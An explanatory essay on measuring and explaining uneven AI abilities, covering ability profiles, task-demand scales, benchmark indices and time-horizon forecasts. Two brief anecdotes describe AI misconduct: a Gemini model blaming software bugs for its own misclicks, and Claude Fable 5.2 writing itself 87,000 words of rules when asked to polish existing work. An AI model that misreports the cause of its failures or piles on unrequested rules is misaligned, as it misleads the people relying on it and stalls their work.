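Burden and colleagues applied their layout to 68 agents entered in the Animal-AI Olympics competition, using 69 of its tasks. Two agents with similar scores had very different profiles. One, cocel, succeeded 36 per cent of the time, with an estimated vision of 1.07 out of 1.9 but a navigation ability of only 0.25 out of 5.3. Another, ocorcoll-AI, succeeded 39 per cent of the time with the reverse pattern, 0.31 for vision and 1.65 for navigation. These estimates are rough, and ocorcoll-AI's navigation estimate has a margin of error of ±0.90.

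The researchers also predicted results on tasks they had left out of the analysis. For agents that succeeded between 20 and 70 per cent of the time, the layout predicted these results better than the agent's average did. Burden and colleagues say the other agents' results had too little variation to explain. The formula may also be partly responsible. As published, it gives an agent with the highest possible vision an 87 per cent chance of seeing even the largest reward, so it can't describe the several entrants that succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

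Nobody knows the true abilities of these agents, so the researchers split into two teams for a stricter test. One team invented 30 agents and simulated their results on tests of object permanence. The other had to work out each agent's abilities from the results alone, and described about 75 per cent of them correctly. It did especially well with agents that had object permanence but failed because of another weakness.

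The analysis didn't recognise the "fraudsters", which used tricks such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. It also misjudged an agent that had good object permanence only when the reward was under a cup. The cup tasks were the only tests of object permanence without platforms, and the layout didn't record the type of task. The analysis therefore suggested that this agent lacked object permanence and was bad at platforms.

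The typical error for object permanence was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1 across all 30 agents. Guessing 0.5 every time would do almost as well (0.29) if true abilities were spread evenly over the scale. For the 13 agents built only from features in the layout, the error fell to 0.13. A layout can separate the explanations its designers thought of, but it can't reveal one they left out, so it doesn't replace the kind of experiment that exposed Clever Hans.

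### Rating tasks by their demands

Distance and size are easy to measure, but most questions for language models have no such obvious properties. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, including logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. Five cover kinds of knowledge, such as natural science and everyday facts.

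The last two scales cover other sources of difficulty. Atypicality measures how unlikely a question is to have appeared elsewhere, which matters because a model may have memorised a common one. Volume measures how long a competent person would need to finish the task. Ten simple additions demand no more quantitative reasoning than one, but a model that gets each right 95 per cent of the time will get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also record the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75 per cent for a question with four choices.

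Each scale runs from 0, meaning the question doesn't need the ability, to 5 or more. Every level has a description and three examples. In a well-known test of social understanding, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for it may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a level for each. The figure for how closely GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale. Zhou and colleagues describe this figure as a rank correlation in one place and as an index of agreement in another. The difference matters because an index of agreement can be high even when the ratings hardly vary.

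The ratings also show which abilities existing benchmarks require. The ADeLe Team, which created the scales, compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were meant to measure with those that their questions could measure in practice. The overlap was 40 per cent for the best benchmark and zero for nine others, including sets of questions from the LSAT and SAT entrance exams. A benchmark with zero overlap can still require the intended ability. For example, questions about time that are all equally hard require reasoning about time, but they can't show how good a model is at it.

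### From ratings to ability curves

To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues plot a model's success rate against the level of demand for that ability and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. At each level, they use only questions on which no other demand is higher, so that other demands are less likely to cause the failures. For natural science, this left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions, and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3.

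This figure is more stable than an average score. Llama answered 62 per cent of those questions correctly. If the test contained 500 copies of each level-5 question, Llama's average would fall below 40 per cent, but its success rate at each level and the curve would stay the same. The estimate also doesn't depend on the human averages behind the jaggedness index or on other models' scores.

That independence addresses a limitation of factor analysis. The ADeLe Team points out that an ability shared by every model in a sample, or missing from all of them, creates no differences between models, so it can't appear as a factor. But a strong factor across models is compatible with uneven profiles, so the team goes too far in arguing that it is inconsistent to call models jagged while accepting that they have only one to three underlying capabilities.

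The measured abilities also depend partly on the test. A question at level 4 on one demand can be at any level from 0 to 4 on the others. If a new battery had more questions that combined difficult science with difficult logic, a model would probably fail more often, and its measured knowledge of science would fall. Zhou and colleagues also add an imaginary result to every curve, a success rate of zero at level 20, and give it half the total weight. Estimates above level 5, where there were few real questions, depend heavily on that assumption.

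Among the 15 models tested, knowledge depended mostly on size. Models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and quantitative reasoning. More surprisingly, they also did better at understanding other minds, though this result comes from only about 300 questions.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues next tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would get right. For each model, they trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on the 18 demands and the guessing measure. They compared this forest with one trained on a numerical summary of each question's words, and with a small Llama model trained on the questions themselves.

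The table shows how often each method gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The averages give more weight to more accurate models:

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Summary of words | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

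Predictions from the demand ratings were no better than the trained Llama's on familiar tasks, but they worsened less as the questions became less familiar. Their predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates. On new benchmarks, the average gap was 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the trained Llama.

The advantage was smallest for reasoning models, which most resemble today's systems. On new benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.710 for OpenAI's o1 and the trained Llama scored 0.704. For GPT-4o, which doesn't reason step by step in the same way, the scores were 0.826 and 0.740. Zhou and colleagues think the battery had too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. The ADeLe Team accepts that much more powerful models have since appeared and wants to extend the scales.

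These results show that ratings of what a question demands predict success on unfamiliar questions better than the question's wording does. They don't show that the 18 abilities are separate, because a random forest can use the ratings without estimating any abilities, and six of the scales were enough to predict almost as well.

### Abilities that compensate and abilities that are required

Suppose a model's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues would predict failure, because the second ability is two levels too low. This assumes that the third ability, which is three levels higher than necessary, can't make up for the shortfall. That depends on the task. Someone with a poor memory for appointments can compensate by planning carefully, but an agent that can't see a reward won't reach it by being good at navigation.

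Burden and colleagues add abilities together when one can replace another and multiply their effects when a task requires both. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, use a formula that can represent either case or something in between. For each ability that a task needs, they subtract the demand from the model's level to get a margin, m. They then combine the K margins into a single number:

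z = −(1/τ) × log[(e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τm_K)) / K]

The chance of success is σ(z), leaving aside a constant. When τ is close to zero, z is the average margin, so strengths fully offset weaknesses. When τ is very large, z is the smallest margin, so the weakest ability decides the result. Prunty and colleagues use τ = 1. For a task that needs two abilities, the three rules give these chances of success:

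| Margins | Average | τ = 1 | Weakest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −2 | 73% | 21% | 12% |
| 10 and −2 | 98% | 21% | 12% |
| 4 and 0 | 88% | 66% | 50% |

With τ = 1, improving the strong ability barely changes the chance of success, while improving the weak one triples it. But the formula divides by the number of abilities, so each weakness counts for less when a task needs more abilities. For a task that needs eight abilities, seven with margins of 4 and one with a margin of −2, the chance of success is 52 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if success depends only on the weakest ability.

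Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 by inventing 20 agents, simulating their answers and checking how well they could recover the agents' abilities. They used each value of τ both to simulate the answers and to analyse them, so the check shows which value makes abilities easiest to recover, not which best describes real models. They acknowledge this and leave the question of which value fits real models to future work.

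### Matching models to workplace tasks

For their main study, Prunty and colleagues rated 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks and inferred the abilities of six models from Google and OpenAI. Every model was strong in factual memory, language and social understanding, whereas planning, reasoning about actions and objects, and object permanence were weak. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were ahead mainly in planning and in combining and controlling information. The models' profiles had similar shapes, with more variation between abilities than between models.

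This unevenness partly depends on the scales. Prunty and colleagues say that the same level on two scales doesn't mean equal difficulty. If level 2 for object permanence is harder than level 2 for factual memory, every model will look weak at object permanence. The average estimates were 0.29 for object permanence and 5.59 for factual memory, a huge gap on a logarithmic scale, although the models correctly answered 46 per cent of the questions involving the first and 59 per cent of those involving the second. No question had a demand of 5, so the factual memory estimate lies beyond the range the researchers tested.

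Each model's estimated overall level also depends on the other models' scores, because the formula uses one constant for all of them. If each model had its own constant, a model with higher abilities and a lower constant would give exactly the same answers as one with lower abilities and a higher constant. When the researchers estimated a separate constant for each invented agent, the true and estimated overall levels correlated at only 0.12. Using one constant for all the agents raised the correlation to 0.98.

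The researchers then asked 410 employees in six fields what their work requires. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, then divided 100 points among the five abilities most important to each activity. Planning, memory and language were important for nearly every activity. A model's suitability for an activity is the average of its abilities on the logarithmic scale, weighted by these points.

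This second step lets strengths offset weaknesses again. If two abilities are equally important, a model with levels of 6 and 0 gets the same score as one with 3 and 3, though the first model might be useless for work that needs both. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and it stayed first for 17 of them when Prunty and colleagues changed how much strengths could offset weaknesses.

Such a stable ranking could help a company decide which model to try first. It doesn't show whether the model would do the work well, because the employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work required. Prunty and colleagues call their method a tool for choosing what to pilot, and say it still needs checking against what happens when companies use the models.

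### Raters, overlapping demands and human scales

Using one language model to rate the questions that evaluate others may seem circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rater only applies rules written by human experts, and that earlier studies found good agreement between such raters and people. The agreement between their own two raters, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, is less reassuring. They dropped two of their 18 abilities because the two models' ratings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.09 or less. One of the two was attention and the control of impulses. For the other 16, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81.

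Averaging two raters, as Prunty and colleagues did, reduces errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they share, such as misjudging a problem that neither can solve. A rater's mistakes can also spread when several studies rely on it. *Scales++* (2025) again uses GPT-4o, with 16 of the scales from Zhou and colleagues, to choose small sets of questions that stand in for whole benchmarks.

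Overlapping demands are harder to fix. Difficult questions tend to need many abilities at once, so a failure doesn't show which one is weak, just as when rewards are always both small and hidden. In the battery that Zhou and colleagues used, the scale for learning and abstraction correlated above 0.8 with two others. They reply that some questions will still be high on one scale and low on the other, which is true, but the estimates then depend on those few questions. Prunty and colleagues merged their 16 abilities into eight groups, which makes the estimates more stable but can't show which ability within a group is weak. A better solution is to write questions that change one demand at a time.

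The scales also describe what a task demands of a person, and a machine may do the task differently. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, for which people rely on planning and practised routines, while AI may rely more on patterns in its training data. The ratings can then miss what makes a task hard for the machine. For example, when Kawakatsu and colleagues moved the labels on their contour plots, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy halved. A rater using human scales would probably give both versions nearly the same demands and therefore predict nearly the same accuracy. Evaluators can add a scale for label position, much as Burden and colleagues allowed for agents that prefer to turn left or right, but they first need an experiment to discover that the position matters.

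## Why some AI abilities advance before others

Rating the demands of tasks can show that a model is stronger in one ability than in another, but not how that difference arose. Abilities can separate quickly, as shown by two benchmarks on which AI initially did almost equally badly. Tier 4 of FrontierMath contains problems that mathematicians drew from their own research. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often judges rate the result at least as good as a human professional's.

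| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Best recent score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

The mathematics scores come from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, by the journalist henry (2026). *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the other benchmark, reports the 2.5 per cent, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the 41.3 per cent. The recent mathematics score is GPT-6 Astra's, while the recent freelance score is Claude Fable 5.2's. Astra scored only about 21 per cent on the freelance projects, so the gap between its own two scores is wider.

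Epoch AI also corrected 12 of the mathematics test's 50 problems and removed seven after OpenAI found more errors than expected. These changes explain very little of the rise. Even if no model could have passed those 19 problems, a score of 5 per cent on all 50 would equal only about 8 per cent on the other 31.

The proposed explanations for why some AI abilities advance before others concern a model's training data, how easily its answers can be checked, which abilities its developer paid to improve, and how much learning one skill helps with another.

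### What there is to learn from

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in huge collections of text, a stage called pretraining. We would expect it to do best on tasks that the text covers densely. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* makes this precise by placing tasks along a line. The model knows the right answers at scattered points and has to estimate the answers in between. For a task at distance a from the nearest known point on one side and b from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is

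ab / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two. Averaged over a gap of length X, it is X/6.

The paper compares this to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the pylons are the things the model knows. The average error is 0.33 on the short spans and 1.33 on the long ones. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and halves both errors, but the error on the long spans is still four times as large. So more data can make a model better at everything without changing its relative strengths and weaknesses.

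A developer who knew where a model's training data were sparse could add new data there, but only if somebody had written the missing knowledge down, and often nobody has. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk Toner gave in October 2025, describes a colleague who manages finances at a Georgetown University research centre. The colleague has to use several awkward websites, recognise which guidance is out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception. Little of this knowledge could be pasted into a model's input, whereas a programmer can paste in a whole codebase.

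A lack of training examples matters less when a model has access to the information it needs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard into a games console, a task for which he could find no public instructions. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on the first attempt.

### Answers that a computer can check

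After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. This requires a quick and reliable score. A computer can run a program against tests or compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, and Toner thinks this is why mathematics and coding have advanced so fast. Business strategy is much harder to score because the results may take years to appear. Planning a child's summer camps isn't intellectually demanding, but it depends on friends, dates and reviews that are hard to turn into a score.

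FrontierMath fits this explanation well. For Tier 4, mathematicians spent weeks on research in their own fields and then condensed each result into a question that a computer could mark.

Easy verification also helps after training, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). A model can write its own tests, run them, and keep fixing whatever fails, so mistakes slow the project but seldom ruin it.

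A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time. If it notices an error, it tries the step once more, with the same chance of success. An error that remains ruins the task. The table shows how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it falls to half:

| Errors the model notices | Steps |
|---|---|
| None | 69 |
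| Half | 137 |
| 96% | 1,397 |
| All | 6,931 |

Noticing half the errors only doubles the length, while noticing 96 per cent multiplies it by twenty, with no change in the model's skill at the steps themselves.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a person would need, that it completes at a stated success rate. In March 2026, a Redwood Research post estimated that the 50 per cent horizon was somewhere between a month and several years for real software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is about 20 times as long as on the standard tasks used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Redwood had expected a factor of about four. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, the post estimated that the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and so 40 to 60 times shorter than on the easily checked ones.

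These estimates come from one researcher, who based them partly on trials with software he wrote to coordinate AI agents. They also assume a 50 per cent success rate, which is low. Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 the 50 per cent horizon on such tasks would be years to decades, but the 90 per cent horizon only hours or days. If every step carried the same risk of failure, as in the calculation above, the 90 per cent horizon would be about 15 per cent of the 50 per cent one. The much larger gap in the forecast suggests that some projects contain obstacles the model can't get past however often it tries. Performance may therefore be very uneven even among software tasks that are easy to check.

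One such obstacle is the need for a good idea, which can hold AI back even when answers are easy to check. In the same trials, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects. On an AI research problem that was also easy to check but already well optimised, their progress amounted to between a few days' and a little over a week's work. They mostly tinkered, and were poor at choosing which ideas to pursue. In mathematics, FrontierMath now includes 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős, for which a computer can check every line of a proof. Astra had solved only two of them by September 2026, as henry reports.

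Whether a computer can check the work only partly explains Fable 5.2's results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 still leads Fable 5.2 on two benchmarks where a judge rates the finished work, as we would expect if training mainly improves performance on checkable tasks. But he also lists the Remote Labor Index among Fable 5.2's large gains, and that benchmark depends on judgement too. Either developers have found usable ways to score work that requires judgement, or skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to it.

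### What developers pay to improve

Developers have limited money and staff, and they have reason to spend them where customers will pay most. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) predicts that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mainly from a few sectors that can use the best models profitably. Its benchmark covers fields such as chip design, law and trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. If developers set priorities the same way, abilities that matter mostly in the excluded sectors will lag even if they are no harder to learn. High value doesn't guarantee quick success, though. When the benchmark came out in November 2026, the best model scored 12 per cent.

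Differences between companies' models are consistent with the companies having different priorities. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares models on indices that combine many benchmarks. OpenAI's Astra scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 for software. Claude's tilt toward software resembles the one Epoch AI found in earlier Claude models, so it has lasted through several generations. The scores can't show whether spending caused the tilt, because the companies also differ in data and methods they don't publish.

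Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to derive unevenness from the fact that any training budget is finite. Each training step changes the model's parameters in the direction g that most reduces its errors on the training objective. For each ability C, there is also a direction ∇C that would improve that ability fastest. The share of a step that goes to ability i is

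Eᵢ = |∇Cᵢ · g| / Σⱼ |∇Cⱼ · g|

The budget is the total distance the parameters move during training, and Wᵢ is the share of it that goes to ability i. This share is larger when the two directions agree more closely.

Shu and Wei assume that abilities change smoothly, that no step makes any of the studied abilities worse, and that each unit of budget spent on an ability improves it by at least α and at most β. If Wᵢ is the budget spent on ability i, that ability then gains between αWᵢ and βWᵢ, apart from small errors. They conclude that a concentrated budget must produce uneven gains, with a variance of at least α² times the variance of the Wᵢ.

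That holds if α and β are equal, but not in general. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. Training first spends two units on coding, which gains 1 point per unit, and then one unit on planning, which gains 2 points. Coding received twice as much of the budget, but both abilities gained 2 points, so the unevenness is zero. The theorem implies it should be at least 0.25. An uneven budget leads to an uneven profile only if the abilities gain about the same amount per unit of budget.

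Shu and Wei also prove that giving one ability more of a fixed budget lowers the minimum gain that the theory guarantees for the others, though their actual gains could still rise. The shares add up to 1 by definition, so a larger share for one ability always means a smaller share for the rest. If two abilities improve through exactly the same changes to the parameters, each gets a share of one half, even though neither reduces the other's gain.

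Abilities can help or hinder one another, and the theory measures this by the angle between their directions. Training on coding improves planning if the two directions are similar and makes it worse if they are opposite. How much a fixed budget forces developers to choose between abilities therefore depends on how well skills carry over, which the theory takes as given. The paper contains no experiments, but it makes predictions that a developer could test. For example, the way a model's training is divided early on should predict the unevenness of its abilities better than its size does.

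### Whether one skill improves others

Epoch AI's "deep" and "contingent" worlds differ in how well skills carry over. In the deep world, any successful training improves every ability, while in the contingent world, developers have to invest in each ability separately. The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of web text, yet they overtook specialised systems on a wide range of language tasks.

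An invented example shows why benchmark scores look alike in the two worlds. In the deep world, each unit of money adds 5 points to both mathematics and vision, whichever one the developer spends it on. In the contingent world, it adds 10 points to the ability the developer spends it on and nothing to the other:

| Developer | Spent on mathematics | Spent on vision | Scores in the deep world | Scores in the contingent world |
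|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 |
| S | 6 | 0 | 30 and 30 | 60 and 0 |

P, Q and R have the same scores in both worlds, and mathematics and vision scores correlate perfectly across the three. Only S, which neglects vision, has scores that differ between the worlds, so we need its scores to tell which world we are in. Real developers who want to sell a general-purpose model behave more like P, Q and R than like S.

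Epoch AI regards developers' heavy investment in specialised training tasks for particular industries as better evidence for the contingent world than anything in the benchmark scores, since developers would need these tasks less if general training improved everything. This evidence isn't conclusive, because specialised training might turn out to carry over well. In a fully contingent world, models could still keep improving at everything, but only if developers kept paying for each gain.

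An improvement in one skill may carry over to others fully, partly or not at all. To measure how much carries over, researchers could train some copies of a model on a single skill and other copies on an equal amount of mixed material. Without the second group, an improvement in other skills might come from extra training of any kind. If the copies trained on mathematics ended up 20 points ahead of the others in mathematics and 5 points ahead in planning, a quarter of the gain would have carried over. The result might be quite different for another pair of skills, or if the copies were trained on planning instead of mathematics.

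Other evidence is weaker and can be read either way. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 became much better at controlling robots, including on tasks for which it had no explicit training. Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that the model outperformed most AI systems built specifically to control robots on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. This suggests that not every skill needs separate training. But the model may have been trained on related tasks, and without a comparison like the one above, we can't tell which part of its training helped.

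Judgement seems to carry over less well. Redwood Research describes AI models as having poor "taste", meaning they often choose badly when the right choice isn't obvious. It attributes taste mostly to pretraining or to reinforcement learning in the same field, and thinks taste doesn't yet transfer well between fields. Pretraining has improved perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI overall, which would explain why taste lags. This is an informed impression from working with the models, not a measurement.

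### Whether the unevenness will last

Toner expects AI to stay uneven for some time because some tasks are hard to score, some knowledge is hard to write down, some users face adversaries, and some work depends on physical experience. Military users face people trying to mislead their AI, as does any business whose AI reads messages from strangers, but a scientist using AI with her own students does not. Physical experience matters even in work that people could do by video call. Toner's husband, a chemist, learned from a senior colleague who had spent decades building and repairing equipment, and she doubts that a model without such practice could give the same advice.

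She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, but she disagrees with those who skip to that end point and ignore the order in which abilities arrive. If progress is uneven, people who want AI to help with safety research or defence against cyberattacks need to push those uses forward now rather than wait for AI to become good at them.

The argument for convergence, as Toner describes it, is that AI will soon be able to do AI research and will then fix its own remaining weaknesses. She also cites a chart by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, then extends the line to an automated researcher. Giving each model a single human age assumes that its abilities rise together.

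Some of her examples are out of date. She describes a Google Gemini model that kept clicking in the wrong place while trying to sell merchandise online and blamed software bugs. OpenAI now reports that Astra scores 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Progress in robotics may also narrow the gap between AI's performance on mental and physical work sooner than her argument suggests.

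Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. He says its remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. When he asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, neither he nor other AI models found major errors. But the first version was joyless, the second was a children's game about ringing bells, and its explanations of poems ignored what Auden had said about them. The model did not notice any of these problems itself, but fixed each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out.

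The same weakness limits long projects in the earlier calculation, where the ability to repair errors helps only if the model notices them. In software, a failed test can reveal an error, but Mollick had to notice for himself that a website was dull. He isn't sure whether the model's taste was poor, its taste differed from his, or his instructions were too vague. 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same experiments, describes another case. After Fable 5.2 had led teams of AI agents that built 328 virtual worlds in two days, Mollick told it to stop adding more and polish the ones it had. It responded by writing itself 87,000 words of rules.

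Mollick may be too quick to say that AI no longer makes simple errors. He gave the model large creative projects, which rarely test a basic skill on its own. In tests designed to provoke basic mistakes, Claude Opus 5.5, released only weeks earlier, still made them when researchers moved the labels on contour plots. His examples do show that a model can make few factual errors in months' worth of work and still need someone to tell it what is wrong.

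Whether unevenness is shrinking also depends on how we measure it, as it did for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In the bridge example, doubling the number of pylons halves the difference between the errors but leaves their ratio unchanged. A user who can cross any span under 6 metres could cross only the short spans before and can now cross them all, so for that user the unevenness has disappeared.

A benchmark's maximum score can make abilities seem to converge faster than they do. The difference between the best scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and the Remote Labor Index grew from about 2.5 points to 56 in little over a year. It will almost certainly shrink now, because the mathematics score can rise by only 2.4 points. Harder tests would show whether mathematical ability was still improving faster.

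The argument that AI research will remove the remaining weaknesses depends on which abilities that research needs. Redwood Research finds that little of it is easily checked software work. Most experiments are expensive to run, or take judgement to design and interpret, so improving the lagging abilities would require those same abilities. However, much progress comes from fairly routine research, and very fast engineers with mediocre taste could still speed it up considerably. Current models haven't reached the standard of a good employee even at a research organisation's ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two with the highest overall scores on Epoch AI's index, met this standard on real tasks from Epoch AI.

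## Predicting untested performance from one index or several

Epoch AI's capabilities index gives each model a single number. The models that lead the index still fell short at Epoch AI's own work, so a high overall score doesn't replace testing a model on the work itself. But most models have no score on most tests, so anyone choosing a model or planning for the next one has to estimate the missing scores. The simplest way is to assume that one number per model is enough to predict them.

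### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the index on one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the measurement layouts. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope, α, sets how fast scores rise around that point. It is steep when the benchmark's questions are about equally hard.

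The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 2, and the easy one has a difficulty of 1. Model A was tested only on the easy benchmark and scored 50 per cent, so its capability is 1. Model B scored 88 per cent on the easy benchmark, which makes its capability 2, and 27 per cent on the hard one, which makes that benchmark's difficulty 2.5. Model C was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 73 per cent, so its capability is 3, compared with 1 for Model A.

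If every slope is positive, a single index implies that all benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The models can still be uneven by human standards. If every model reads clocks badly, for example, the formula gives the clock benchmark a high difficulty. The formula fails only when a model is unusually good or bad at something compared with other models.

When Ho and colleagues predicted scores they had left out of the fit, the typical error was about 10 percentage points (mean squared error 0.0098). They also checked whether the index mostly reflects preparation for well-known tests by comparing nine benchmarks on which major developers had published results with ten on which they hadn't. Estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the first group, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. This partly answers Epoch AI's question about benchmarks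 that no developer has prepared for, although developers may also train for tests whose results they never publish.

### From the index to a time horizon

An index value means little on its own, so Ho and colleagues related it to METR's time horizons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve to an AI agent's success rate against those times. The agent's time horizon is the task time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

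Using about 60 per cent of the models with both measures, and keeping the rest for checking, Ho and colleagues arrived at

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The index explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). The median R² for individual benchmarks was 0.62. The paper doesn't give a unit for the horizon, but the values make sense in minutes. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, and 3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58 = 5.20, so the index implies a horizon of e^5.20, or about 181 minutes. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes.

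Small errors in the index greatly change the horizon. Adding 0.1 units to the index multiplies the horizon by 1.45, and adding a whole unit multiplies it by 40.

The best models' capabilities had been rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate the time horizon doubles about every four months. Ho and colleagues extended this trend to October 2028 and projected a capability of about 4.4 units and a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

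The 17-week figure corresponds to a capability of 4.5 units, not 4.4, and counts every hour of the week. METR's horizons measure working time, so 2,800 hours is about 70 working weeks of 40 hours. A capability of 4.4 would give about 48 working weeks.

### Checking the forecast

Epoch AI now publishes the index on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models had capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one original unit equals about 24 points, and the forecast growth is about 13 points a year. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, whereas the paper used least squares. For GPT-4, it converts the original 1.60 to 125, close to the current score of 126.

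So far the index has stayed close to the forecast. Growth of 13 points a year from GPT-5 would have brought the best model to 161 by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. With data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Extending that trend to October 2028 gives about 195, and the forecast of 4.4 units converts to 192.

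A forecast that has matched results for one year may not match them for two more. A forecast made in September 2024 would have been too low, because reasoning models were just arriving and the earlier growth rate was only 6 points a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Another change in how developers train models could also end the current trend.

The time-horizon half of the forecast has done worse. The table converts index scores with the published formula and compares the results with METR's measurements:

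| Model | Index | Horizon implied by index | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 3.0 hours | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 6.5 hours | About 12 hours |

The two Claude measurements come from a METR employee's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have the same index, but Opus 4.5's horizon is about twice as long. METR's tasks are mostly software, so this fits Epoch AI's finding that Claude models tilt towards software.

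Measurement error could explain some of the difference. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the 6.5 hours that the index implies. METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. *How to game the METR plot* criticises a similar shortage of tasks in 2025, when the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours and only 14 tasks fell in that range.

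METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Fable 5's index converts to 21 hours, so these tasks can no longer be used to test the conversion for the best models. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI's trend converts to about 66 hours. The METR employee predicted 24 hours in January, but raised the guess to over 100 after seeing the result for Opus 4.6.

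The employee also doubts that the measure will mean the same thing for such long tasks. A team can divide a project that would take one person months, but it can't usefully split an hour of debugging. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects, and its time horizon could jump without a comparable jump in the index.

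### Where a single index misses

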